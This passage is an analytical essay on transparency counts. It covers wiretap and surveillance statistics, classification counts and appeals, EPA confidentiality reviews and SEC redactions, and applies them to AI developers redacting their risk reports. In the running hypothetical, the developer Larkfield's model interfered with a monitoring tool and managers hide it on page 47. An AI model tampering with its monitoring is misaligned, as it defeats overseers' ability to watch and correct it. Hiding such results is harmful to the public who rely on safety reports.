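The results differed by country. American companies tended to give detailed figures but made weak promises to notify customers. British law barred companies from publishing figures on interception warrants, so they wrote more about the law. Vodafone produced a 147-page annex on the legal rules in the countries where it operated, but it had not published a new disclosure statement since 2015. Bell Canada published no report. Two other Canadian companies, Shaw and Videotron, reported requests in bands of 0–100, citing voluntary government guidelines that they otherwise followed only in part. Ballard and Parsons call these bands an illusion of transparency, because readers couldn't tell whether the companies had received any requests.

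Some companies responded to criticism. TekSavvy, a Canadian internet provider, began with an open letter that answered critics' questions, and later clarified and changed its policies in response to others. After critics attacked Verizon for not promising to notify customers about requests, it promised to do so where the law allowed. These cases suggest that a published report gives critics something specific to ask a company to improve. But the scores measure the quality of the reports, and Ballard and Parsons say they did not test whether better reports made companies or governments more accountable.

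Companies also have a simpler reason to publish, which is that the reports can make them look good. In *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, Reid, Ringel and Pendleton (2024) analysed 88 technology companies' reports with data from 2021 and classified each by its apparent motive, its audience and how the company presented itself. Most reports addressed users and informed them without inviting a dialogue. Most companies presented themselves as protecting users' data and standing up for their rights. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it helps explain why so many companies volunteered. Reporting a large number of requests makes the government look intrusive and lets the company say how carefully it checks them.

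### When a company reports on itself

An AI developer that published a count of its redactions would be reporting on its own conduct instead of a government's. A high count would make it look secretive, and the developer couldn't blame anyone else. The rapid spread of company reports on government requests is therefore a poor guide to how many AI developers would voluntarily publish redaction counts.

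OpenAI and Anthropic have both published half-yearly figures on government requests for user data, so they evidently have staff who can log confidential events and turn the log into public totals. But these figures don't show what the companies left out of their safety documents.

Reports on content moderation are a closer parallel, because companies use them to count their own decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. In 2023, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh compared 13 companies' reports with the Santa Clara Principles, 2018 guidelines on what such reports should contain. A dozen big technology companies had endorsed the principles, but none of the 13 fully met them, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Tech transparency reports are a big mess*. Snapchat met the requirement to publish total removals and suspensions. Most companies didn't break their figures down by country,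 and Google combined some figures across its products, so readers couldn't separate removals on YouTube from removals in search results. Reid and colleagues note that the study found "vast discrepancies" in the data companies published.

Urman says that companies sometimes release only information that helps their image, which she calls "transparency washing". The comparison can't show how often this explains a gap, since a company may also leave out a breakdown because it is expensive to produce. Whatever their reasons, the companies chose what to publish, and endorsing a common standard didn't make their reports comparable. AI developers could likewise endorse a standard for counting redactions and each follow only the parts that suited them.

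### Two counts of the same events

Reports on government requests have a great advantage over most other totals because two parties record the same events. The government knows how many demands it sent, and the companies know how many they received. If the totals differ, somebody has made a mistake or hidden something, or the two sides counted differently.

Albert Gidari, a privacy lawyer, used phone companies' reports to check the official figures on wiretaps. American judges must report the wiretaps they authorise, and prosecutors the ones they requested, to the federal courts' administrative office, which sends Congress the totals in a yearly Wiretap Report. The total for 2014 was 3,554. In *Wiretap Numbers Don’t Add Up*, published by Just Security, Gidari added up the 2014 figures from AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile and got 10,712, three times as many, even though the four carriers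 didn't receive every wiretap order in the country.

He then tested some innocent explanations:

- **Extensions.** A carrier might count an extended wiretap twice, while the courts count it once. But there were only 1,532 extensions in 2014. Adding them all would raise the official total to about 5,100, still less than half of the carriers' figure.
- **Timing.** The courts count a wiretap in the year it ends, and carriers may count it in the year it starts. This moves some wiretaps from one year to the next, but each year gains about as many as it loses.
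- **Duplicates.** A court might send the same order to several carriers. But 96 per cent of wiretaps were on mobile phones or similar devices, and only one carrier serves each device. The other carriers would have had nothing to install or count, as Gidari argued in a follow-up for Just Security.

The difference was still there a year later. In *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up*, Gidari (2016) reported that the courts counted 4,148 wiretaps in 2015, while the four carriers counted 11,633. Facebook reported another 296 and Google another 15. Gidari also pointed to a state prosecutor who had reportedly wiretapped her boyfriend, a detective, for a year using a judge's forged signature. The carrier had presumably counted that wiretap, but no judge could have reported it, because no judge had signed the order.

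An official study confirmed several years later that the Wiretap Report was unreliable. Senator Ron Wyden asked the judiciary in 2017 for better reporting on surveillance, and the courts' own research centre then ran focus groups and surveys between 2019 and 2021. The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021) reports that all participants considered the Wiretap Report inaccurate. Gidari was one of them, but prosecutors and judges also described problems. They were unsure, for example, whether adding a phone to an investigation counted as a new wiretap. Some states refused to report, and the administrative office had no power to make them. The study supports Gidari's suspicion that the official figures were too low, though it doesn't show how much of the gap came from missing reports and how much from different ways of counting.

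The official records are still incomplete. For 2024, judges reported 558 wiretaps for which prosecutors sent no matching information, according to U.S. Courts. Reported wiretaps fell 24 per cent the next year, to 1,735, according to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). Readers would need the carriers' totals for both years to judge whether the police installed fewer wiretaps or officials reported fewer of them.

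Gidari's comparison worked because both sides published exact figures. Bellon and colleagues tried something similar with national security letters, but the companies published theirs only in bands. The official number of letters was higher than the sum of the companies' upper limits, because many recipients don't publish reports. Seventeen companies had combined the letters with other national security requests, so the researchers had to leave their figures out. The midpoints of the remaining bands rose and fell roughly in line with the official count, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers could conclude only that the two sources were not inconsistent, since bands this wide could hide a substantial error in either.

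The researchers had more success comparing two sets of exact government figures. For 2021, one official report gave the number of requests for information in the letters as 39,214, and another gave it as 31,825. The higher figure was 23 per cent too high, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had publicly pointed this out before they told the government. In the figures for 2019, someone had apparently swapped two digits, turning 19,061 into 19,601. Anyone who compared the reports could have seen both errors, so publishing two counts is not much of a check unless somebody has the time and a reason to compare them.

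Usually, only the AI developer can count its redactions. When Larkfield removes 40 paragraphs from a risk report, nobody outside the company receives them, so nobody else can publish a total to compare with Larkfield's. Outsiders can, however, count the tests they run themselves. Suppose an independent laboratory had carried out the toxin test that Larkfield left out of its report. If the laboratory published the number of tests it had run for each developer, readers could check Larkfield's count against that number without learning anything about toxins.

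## What has counting classified information achieved?

The US government counted its new secrets every year from 1980 to 2017, then suspended the count to look for a better method. The reported number fell by 85 per cent between 2005 and 2016, but nobody could establish how much of the fall was real. The count also never showed whether the secrets were justified. Inspections and appeals have revealed more about whether they were, although they cover only a tiny fraction of the documents.

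American officials classify information if they expect its release to harm national security. They mark it Confidential if they expect damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Agencies can then withhold it under FOIA's Exemption 1. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), established in 1978 and now part of the National Archives, oversees the system and collected the counts.

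### Original and derivative decisions

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the president, the vice president and officials with specific authority can make it. They record their decisions in security classification guides, which everyone else uses to determine what to classify. Derivative classification happens when someone with a security clearance copies, summarises or uses classified information in a new document. An official who decides that the range of a new radar is Secret makes one original decision. If engineers then mention the range in 500 emails, they make 500 derivative decisions about that one secret.

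The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, followed the yearly count of original decisions.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions reported |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 258,633 |
| 2014 | 46,800 |
| 2015 | 53,425 |
| 2016 | 39,240 |

Agencies also reported some 55 million derivative decisions in 2016, about 1,400 for every original one. Original decisions were at their lowest since the count began, but the total of both kinds had more than doubled since fiscal 2008, when Pozen's figure was 23.4 million. Part of that increase may reflect a change in counting. In fiscal 2009 ISOO began asking agencies to estimate all their classified electronic documents, including emails, many of which officials may have been writing for years without counting them.

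AI developers also make both kinds of decision. If Larkfield's managers decide that the design of their monitoring tool is a trade secret, and staff then remove it from ten paragraphs of the risk report, the company has made one rule and ten redactions. The redaction on page 47 could have been improper even under a reasonable rule, if someone stretched the rule to cover an embarrassing test result. Page 47 would appear in a count of Larkfield's redactions but not in a count of its rules.

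### Was the fall real?

Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists (2017), thought the record low in original classification decisions probably reflected a real reduction in secrecy under President Obama, if the errors in the count had stayed roughly constant. He cautioned that ISOO had added up estimates from dozens of agencies, which used inconsistent and sometimes unreliable samples. The count also gave every secret the same weight, whether it was historically important or an administrative detail.

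The State Department's Inspector General had already found a large gap in the department's figures. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Inspector General reported in September 2016 that the department had not validated its estimates and had missed some of its classification activity, including classified documents created in the Office of the Secretary. Those presumably include some of the department's most sensitive papers.

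ISOO's acting director, William Cira, was not surprised or especially troubled. He said an exact count wasn't feasible and that ISOO suggested that agencies examine a sample and extrapolate from it. Almost none of the people who collected the data had access to a trained statistician. Cira accepted that the method might seem crude, but said agencies had applied it consistently for a very long time.

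A consistent counting method produces a reliable trend only if agencies miss the same share of decisions every year. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 original classification decisions one year and 500 a few years later. If its sample catches 60 per cent both times, it reports 600 and then 300, and readers correctly see a fall of half. If the sample catches 60 per cent the first time and 30 per cent the second, the agency reports 600 and then 150, and the fall looks like three quarters. The State Department could have produced this error without changing its method, by moving sensitive work into the Secretary's office.

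Even the direction of change was sometimes unclear. In its account of ISOO's next report, the Federation of American Scientists says original classification decisions rose in 2017 for the first time in four years. Yet the published figures had also risen between 2014 and 2015.

Even a real fall in original decisions might not mean less secrecy. Once a classification guide covers a subject, officials can classify any number of new documents on it without another original decision. Agencies had 2,865 guides before a 2017 review led them to cancel 221. If the guides had become more comprehensive, original decisions would have fallen while the amount of classified material grew.

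### The end of the count

ISOO's director suspended the count in September 2018. Bradley (2018), in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*, told agencies not to submit their usual figures on classification decisions or their estimates of what the system cost. He described this as the first step in a multiyear effort to modernise the reporting and measure the health of the system more accurately. Agencies still had to report on their inspections of their own programmes.

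Seven years later, ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) still had no count of classification decisions. It gave staffing figures instead. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 officials with the authority to make original classification decisions. The equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees worked mainly on declassification, and 649 on agencies' self-inspections.

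The number of officials authorised to create secrets doesn't measure how many they create. At one agency that ISOO inspected, four people held this authority and none had used it in nearly 15 years. ISOO believes that many officials who hold the authority don't need it.

Agencies again report some of their costs, but those figures are no more reliable than the old counts. They reported spending $1.5 billion on investigations for security clearances in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. ISOO can't tell whether spending varied this much or agencies changed how they accounted for it.

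ISOO had good reason to want better figures, but it stopped the old series before it had a new one, which left the public without even a rough trend. Nobody outside the government can now say whether officials create more secrets than they did in 2017. An AI industry body that wanted to improve a counting rule could avoid this gap by publishing one year's figures under both the old and new rules.

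### Inspecting guides and documents

ISOO also inspects samples of agencies' work, which shows the quality of their decisions, something the totals never measured. In fiscal 2024, its inspectors reviewed nine classification guides line by line from the Department of Commerce, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Eight were deficient. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the guide's user. Two did not give the classification level for each piece of information. Another two did not name the right official or lacked a signature, and one did not properly specify when the information should be declassified.

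A vague guide can cause thousands of bad derivative decisions, so checking nine guides may reveal more than counting every email based on them. But a good guide doesn't guarantee good decisions. At one agency with a compliant guide, none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or even knew it existed.

ISOO therefore reads classified documents too. It examined 161 of them at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent. The most common was citing "multiple sources" for the classification without listing them. Other documents gave the wrong duration or named the wrong authority. These mistakes make a classification harder to check, but they don't prove that the information should have been public. The inspectors also look for documents classified too high or too low, though the report doesn't give a count of these.

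The 34 per cent figure can't be generalised to the whole government, because four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets and created few of their own. For fiscal 2025, ISOO planned to choose agencies partly by their past security incidents and inspection results. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the error rate could rise just because the inspectors visited worse agencies.

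The inspections also exposed a problem with self-reported totals. One agency said it had created hundreds of classified documents, but the inspectors found that most were email replies or forwarded copies.

ISOO has praised the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for a stricter approach. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency requires officials to justify each original classification decision in writing, describe the damage that disclosure would cause and write an unclassified paraphrase of the secret. A similar rule would be awkward for Larkfield, because an honest paraphrase of page 47 would have to mention that the model interfered with a monitoring tool, which the managers want to hide. A harmless paraphrase of a recipe or a password is easy to write.

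### Challenges from insiders

Government employees who hold classified information can formally challenge its classification. They have an advantage over FOIA requesters because they have read the text. The Federation of American Scientists reports that employees made 954 challenges in 2016, about as many as the year before.

The government overturned the classification in more than 40 per cent of challenges in 2015, about 17 per cent in 2016 and 8 per cent in 2017. The rate depends heavily on who complains and about what, so it is unlikely that officials became five times better at classifying information in two years. US Pacific Command accounted for 496 of the 954 challenges in 2016, while the Department of Justice had one. About a quarter of agencies had no programme for challenges, although the rules require one.

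A low number of challenges is ambiguous. The Department of Justice might have classified almost everything correctly, or its employees might not have known that they could object. If Larkfield reported that its staff had challenged none of its 40 redactions, readers would need to know how many employees could see the full text and whether they had a safe way to complain.

### Appeals and selection bias

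Members of the public can ask an agency to review whether a document still needs to be classified. If the agency refuses to declassify it and then rejects an appeal, they can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's office. The CIA can also take part when a case involves its own information. The Information Security Oversight Office reports that the panel decided 14 appeals concerning 33 documents in fiscal 2024.

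| Panel's decision | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 20 | 140 |
| Declassified in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept classified | 7 | 38 |

The panel overruled the agency at least partly on 26 of the 33 documents, an overturn rate of 79 per cent. It fully declassified 61 per cent of the documents, but these made up only 32 per cent of the pages, because the documents it released in part were much longer. The figures don't show how much of those 258 pages the public can now read. One appeal, about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, supplied 18 of the 33 documents, so that case alone could have changed the overturn rate substantially.

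As with FOIA appeals, this rate doesn't apply to all of the agencies' decisions, because people tend to appeal when they expect to win. Suppose an agency keeps 1,000 documents classified, 100 of them without good reason. Requesters appeal against 24 of the unjustified classifications and 16 of the 900 justified ones. If the panel decides every case correctly, it overturns 24 of 40, or 60 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the agency's classifications were wrong.

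In general, the overturn rate among appeals is

a × u / (a × u + (1 − a) × j)

Here a is the share of classifications that are unjustified, u is the chance that someone appeals against an unjustified one, and j is the chance that someone appeals against a justified one. The overturn rate equals a only if u equals j. In the example, u is 24 per cent and j is less than 2 per cent.

The bias can also make the share of unjustified classifications look too low. People may appeal mostly about famous events, where the remaining secrets are well justified, and ignore dull-sounding files that hide misconduct. They also can't appeal against deep secrets. The 24 successful appeals show that at least 2.4 per cent of the 1,000 classifications were unjustified. To estimate the true share, the panel would have to review documents chosen at random.

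The passage of time makes the rate harder to interpret. The panel released in full one set of documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. Officials may have been right to classify them then, and the agency's later refusal to release them may also have been reasonable when it was made. The case number begins with 2014, which suggests that the requester waited about ten years for a decision.

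Others will wait longer. About 1,200 appeals were pending, and the panel received 34 new ones during the year. It decided 14 and closed 44 more because they didn't meet the requirements or the requester had withdrawn. At that pace the backlog would shrink by 24 appeals a year and take about 50 years to clear. An official who classifies a document improperly today has little reason to fear the panel, however often it rules against agencies. In the deterrence condition, p has to include the chance that someone decides the case while the decision still matters.

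### FBI searches for Americans' data

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, has published yearly statistics on surveillance since 2014. The statistics count secret searches and court orders rather than withheld documents, but they resemble redaction counts in that the government is reporting on its own confidential conduct. The government gives exact figures for most of its surveillance activities but makes companies report in bands.

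The most disputed figures concern Section 702 of FISA, which allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. When an American corresponds with one of them, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI can then search its share of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address.

The table combines figures from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the Just Security article *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement.

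| Year | Published count | What the FBI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | Searches, including repeats |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | Searches, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms, with some searches missing |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms, with some searches missing |

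The new counting rule alone lowered the FBI's 2022 figure by about 40 per cent. Under this rule, if ten agents search for the same email address, the FBI counts one search term. If one agent searches for an American's name, passport number and two email addresses, the FBI counts four. The figure therefore measures neither how many searches the FBI ran nor how many people it looked for. ODNI says in its report's summary that the counting method doesn't change, but describes this change in the body.

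Another rule inflates the figure. Agents can run many searches together as a "batch job". If a batch has 50 search terms and only one relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. It does this partly so that its safeguards cover every search in the batch.

ODNI explains these rules and some of the unusual changes in the numbers. For example, the number of Americans' identities that the National Security Agency revealed to other agencies on request nearly doubled in 2025, from 12,873 to 24,487. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, readers might have suspected a general loosening of privacy rules. But ODNI warns that it often can't explain a change without revealing sensitive information.

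### Searches that nobody counted

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are too low by an unknown amount. Just Security reports that in August 2024 the Justice Department learned of an "advanced filter function" in an FBI system. Agents reading a foreign target's messages could pick a name from a list of the target's contacts and see that person's communications. This had the same effect as typing the name into a search box, but the FBI didn't treat it as a search and didn't count it.

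The omission also disabled other safeguards. Agents who used the filter probably did not get the legal approval that Congress had required since April 2024 or record their reasons, and the Justice Department did not audit their use of it. The department took several months to decide whether using the filter counted as a search, and the FBI did not switch it off until early 2025. The department told the surveillance court that it lacked the historical data to determine whether the searches had followed the rules.

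There may be more uncounted searches. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research group that also favours warrants, newspapers reported that the surveillance court had found a similar tool still in use at the FBI in March 2026. The National Security Agency and the CIA reportedly used such tools too, which would make all three agencies' figures for 2025 incomplete. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court ordered the agencies to redesign the tools to comply with the rules on searches for information about Americans.

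The public can't check these accounts because the government has not released the court's opinion, which reportedly explains what is missing from the published total of 7,413. The 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review important opinions for declassification. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration is now breaking the law by keeping this opinion secret. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release on 24 November 2026.

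Agencies have also undercounted by accident. In its 2022 report, ODNI raised one of its counts of 2018 searches for Americans by 43 per cent, from 9,707 to 13,892, after it discovered "previously unrecognized counting errors", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Auditors can find errors in such counts by checking them against the underlying records. In 2007 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the FBI had undercounted its national security letters, which are demands for customer records that also appear in companies' reports. The auditors compared a sample of the FBI's case files with the database behind its reports to Congress and found letters in the files that were missing from the database.

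Larkfield could miscount in a similar way, by accident or on purpose. If its log recorded only text staff removed with the company's redaction software, the total would omit a paragraph someone deleted in an ordinary word processor. An auditor who compared the final internal draft with the published report would find the deletion.

### Why did the FBI search less?

The FBI almost certainly searches for Americans much less often than it did in 2021, though the size of the drop is uncertain because some searches are uncounted. New rules explain the drop better than publishing the counts does.

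A software change probably caused much of the fall in FBI searches of Section 702 data. When agents looked someone up in certain FBI systems, they used to search this data by default unless they opted out. After the change they had to opt in, so searches could fall without agents becoming any more careful. The fall also looks steeper because it is measured from 2021, which CyberScoop reports was an unusually busy year compared with 2020.

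The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how the reforms came about. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers reviewing individual searches found a growing number that broke the rules. In 2018 the surveillance court held that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau applied them, violated Section 702 and the Constitution. The FBI changed its systems in 2019 to make agents write down their reasons for searching for an American, and added further controls in 2021 and 2022 after more criticism from the court.

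The FBI first published its yearly number of searches in 2022, after years of resisting calls to do so. Publishing the number therefore can't have caused the reforms of 2019 and 2021. The court and the reviewers acted on what they had found by reading particular searches, which the public could not see.

Publication may have mattered more for the law that Congress passed in 2024. The figure of 3.4 million gave critics a powerful argument, and the House came within one vote of requiring a warrant. Congress instead required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every FBI search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. The reported count then fell by 90 per cent in a year. ODNI attributes the low numbers largely to technical controls, new policies and agents' caution about following the law. PCLOB, the government's privacy and civil liberties board,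 also found that advance approval had helped reduce violations.

The CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center also publish counts of their search terms for Americans, but the strictest new rules applied only to the FBI. The three agencies' combined total rose from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024 and was 7,724 in 2025. They are only a rough comparison because their work differs from the FBI's, but their total should not have doubled if publication alone made agencies search less.

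Both sides of the debate over a warrant requirement also use the count in their arguments. Opponents cite its fall as proof that the 2024 reforms worked. Supporters answer that the figures are incomplete, and that if they were right, courts could easily handle so few warrant applications. An undercount can therefore weaken the case for more oversight when existing oversight is failing.

A lower count does not always mean better decisions. The Inspector General found that the widespread violations of a few years earlier seemed to have stopped, and that most remaining violations were administrative errors such as typos. That finding relies on oversight reports, which could not cover searches that nobody had logged. Several officials also worried that agents had become too reluctant to search and might miss a serious threat.

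The Justice Department can now audit every one of several thousand logged searches, which would have been close to impossible with 3.4 million. ISOO could never read 55 million derivative decisions, but an AI developer makes far fewer redactions. An auditor could read all 40 of Larkfield's missing paragraphs, about 1,200 words, in less than ten minutes, though judging whether each one was justified would take longer.

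## What happens when regulators check companies' confidentiality claims?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rejected at least part of about two in five confidentiality claims from chemical companies since it began checking them. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, stopped checking redactions in advance, companies redacted more. Checking therefore seems to discourage companies from withholding information, but the evidence doesn't show whether they fear rejection or just dislike the paperwork.

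Companies that make confidentiality claims to regulators resemble AI developers more closely than government agencies do, because they withhold facts about their own products and business. They usually claim these facts as trade secrets, which the state AI laws also allow developers to redact.

### Chemical secrets

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies give the EPA information about the chemicals they make or import. They can claim parts of it as confidential business information, which the agency keeps from the public. Before 2016, companies could often make these claims without giving reasons. The claims didn't expire and the EPA had no general duty to check them, so a company could hide a chemical's name indefinitely unless an official challenged it.

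Since Congress amended the act in June 2016, companies have had to justify most claims in writing. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, the agency has 90 days to review a claim. It must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and a representative sample of at least 25 per cent of other non-exempt claims. If the EPA denies a claim, it gives written reasons, and the company can appeal to a federal district court. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company requests an extension.

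The table shows running totals since the amendments. The earliest figures come from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*, and the middle column comes from EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* (2021).

| | Early figures | January 2021 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 572 | 1,581 | 10,693 |
| All claims approved | 523 | 882 | 6,483 |
| Some or all claims denied | 49 | 699 | 4,210 |
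| Share with a denial | 9% | 44% | 39% |
| Company withdrew all claims | 415 | 430 | 573 |

Between the first two columns, the agency decided 1,009 cases and denied something in 64 per cent of them. The EPA probably reached a different kind of case or began to judge claims more strictly, since companies are unlikely to have become so much less honest so quickly. A denial also doesn't prove abuse, because a company with a real secret can lose by justifying its claim badly. Outsiders can't investigate the reasons from the totals alone, but the EPA also publishes a spreadsheet with a short rationale for each decision.

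The 39 per cent is still a better guide to how common unjustified secrecy is than the overturn rates for freedom-of-information and classification appeals, because the EPA reviews claims without waiting for someone to challenge them. But the agency has a large backlog, and the claims it has reviewed may differ from the rest.

The EPA's statistics have problems. In August 2021 the agency began counting most submissions about several chemicals as several cases, so one notice about twenty chemicals can now produce twenty denials. The 2025 table also gives 25,027 as the total number of cases subject to review, but the decided, withdrawn and pending cases add up to 28,630, even without those that turned out to need no review. The EPA warns that it may have to correct its figures.

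### Did chemical companies claim less?

The withdrawals are the best sign that some companies drop a claim when they have to justify it. In the early figures, companies had withdrawn all their claims in 415 cases, and the EPA had decided 572. By April 2025, there were only 158 more such withdrawals, while the EPA had decided another 10,121 cases. Companies may have been claiming confidentiality out of habit and given up when the EPA started asking for reasons. They may then have made fewer weak claims, although that should have lowered the share of denials, which instead rose.

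The EPA's totals don't show how many submissions contained no confidentiality claims, so nobody can use them to calculate how often companies ask for secrecy. They also don't include the years before 2016.

Companies also have little reason to avoid a doubtful claim if rejection only means that the information becomes public. Suppose that hiding page 47 is worth $3 million to Larkfield, as before, and that a reviewer would reject the redaction 40 per cent of the time. The claim is worth $1.8 million on average, far more than a lawyer would charge to write the justification. If rejection also cost Larkfield the $21 million from the earlier example, the expected cost would be $8.4 million, more than the claim is worth, and Larkfield would publish the page.

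Checking confidentiality claims can lead to substantial corrections. In May 2024, the EPA published the identities of 1,109 chemicals that had been on the confidential part of its national list, according to its *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory*. But the review has been slow. The EPA first extended the deadline from February 2024 to February 2025, then by another year (EPA, 2025).

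Expiry requires less work from officials, because a claim lapses if the company does nothing. The first claims under the amended act reached their ten-year limit in June 2026, and in April the EPA (2026) began publishing a monthly list of those about to expire. The list gives case numbers but not companies' names, as Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* points out, so the public can't easily tell which companies are letting their claims expire. Ten years would be far too long for most AI risk reports, since the models they describe will be obsolete by then.

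### Redacted contracts

Publicly traded American companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, which publishes them. Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of a contract had to send the SEC a confidential treatment request. According to *Silent Treatment* (Wilhelm and Byrne, 2023), the company had to justify each redaction, cite the Freedom of Information Act exemption that covered it, and enclose the full text. If the SEC refused, the company had to file the contract again without the redactions.

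The SEC abolished this requirement for most contracts from 2 April 2019. Companies could then redact information on their own authority if it was immaterial to investors and its release would probably cause competitive harm. In 2020 the SEC replaced the second condition with a weaker one, that the company customarily treats the information as private. Companies still have to list the redacted contracts, put a notice on the first page of each and mark each redaction with brackets. SEC staff can ask for the full text and an explanation, but they check only some filings.

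SEC Commissioner Jackson (2019) dissented in *Statement on Final Rules Implementing FAST Act*. He objected that staff would no longer act as gatekeepers or automatically receive the redacted material, although research had found that redactions hid information that mattered to investors.

Wilhelm and Byrne, two corporate lawyers, estimated the number of redacted documents by searching SEC filings for the phrases companies use to announce redactions.

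| Year | Redacted documents | Per 100 contracts filed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,404 | 11 |
| 2019 | 2,704 | 14 |
| 2020 | 3,944 | 18 |
| 2021 | 4,968 | 19 |
| 2022 | 4,247 | 19 |

The 2022 figure is 61 per cent above the average for 2012 to 2018. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because companies had to use new wording from 2019 and the researchers changed their search terms to match. The researchers also suggest innocent reasons, such as companies growing larger or small companies making redactions they previously couldn't afford to apply for, but they suspect many companies are testing how much they can hide.

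*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022), by the accounting researchers Anne Thompson, Oktay Urcan and Hayoung Yoon, reports a smaller increase in how often companies redacted after the change. SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), an article by Yoon's business school, puts the increase at 23 per cent. Profitable companies, companies that spend heavily on research and companies that file many contracts were the most likely to start redacting, and they are also the most likely to have real trade secrets.

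### Competitors or bad news?

The SEC's old test was hard to satisfy honestly, because information that would help a competitor will often interest an investor too. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon give the example of a contract for aloe vera gel that specified prices and quantities. To test whether redacted information was immaterial, they examined filings from January 2007 to April 2019. Over the 253 trading days after a filing, share prices absorbed information more slowly if the company had redacted the contract. Insiders also traded significantly more shares right after the filing of a redacted contract, which they would have had little reason to do if the missing text was unimportant.

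*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), by Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su, summarises their study, which used short selling as a more direct sign of bad news. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so if they bet against a company more than its known characteristics would explain, they have probably found bad news that its managers also know. These companies filed more redaction requests in the following quarter, even after the researchers allowed for competition. The link was stronger where more of the chief executive's pay was tied to the share price and where large investors monitored the company less.

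Companies' later performance suggests that they redact for both reasons. Those that made requests when short sellers were unusually active tended to have poor profits and share returns afterward, while those that made requests when short sellers were inactive tended to have good ones. Investors could learn little from a combined total about which kind of request a particular company was making.

These requests went to SEC staff, who could read the full text, but this prior review evidently didn't stop companies from hiding bad news. From 2014 to 2018 the SEC formally denied only one request. Companies withdrew 1 per cent of requests after staff objected, and had to narrow their redactions in 11 per cent. Someone who reads a single contract may not realise that its price terms reveal a struggling business. A reviewer of Larkfield's page 47 would have an easier job, because the bad news in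 that paragraph is explicit.

Companies may also redact to avoid attention from the government. Su reports in *Tax-Related Disclosure Costs* that companies under tougher scrutiny from tax authorities were more likely to redact their contracts. However, Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu (2020) found that companies that redacted received more letters from SEC staff questioning their filings and took longer to resolve them. The effect was stronger for letters about proprietary information. This is some evidence that a visible redaction can prompt a regulator to look more closely, which aggregate reporting is also meant to do.

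### Fracking chemicals

Oil and gas companies extract fuel from rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. Since 2011 they have listed the ingredients for each well on FracFocus, a public registry with industry backing, at first voluntarily and later because many states required it. A company can enter "proprietary" or "trade secret" in place of a chemical's identification number. Readers can therefore see and count each claim. But in most states with disclosure rules, companies didn't have to justify them, according to a review by McFeeley (2014).

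The share of fracking chemicals that companies withheld rose at first. Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds* describes Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu's analysis of more than 96,000 forms. Companies withheld 16.5 per cent of chemicals in the period up to April 2015, compared with 11 per cent in an earlier EPA study. Konschnik had expected more complete forms as reporting became compulsory. But companies that mind disclosure least are the most likely to join a voluntary registry, so the rate could have risen because more reluctant companies joined later, even if no company became more secretive.

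Later figures are mixed. In *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024) compared the years 2014 to 2022. The third row of the table is their count of withheld ingredients divided by their count of fracking jobs.

| Measure | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms with at least one trade-secret claim | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| Withheld ingredients, excluding sand and similar materials | 149,141 | 43,595 |
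| The same, per fracking job | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Weight of all withheld ingredients, in pounds | 728 million | 2.96 billion |

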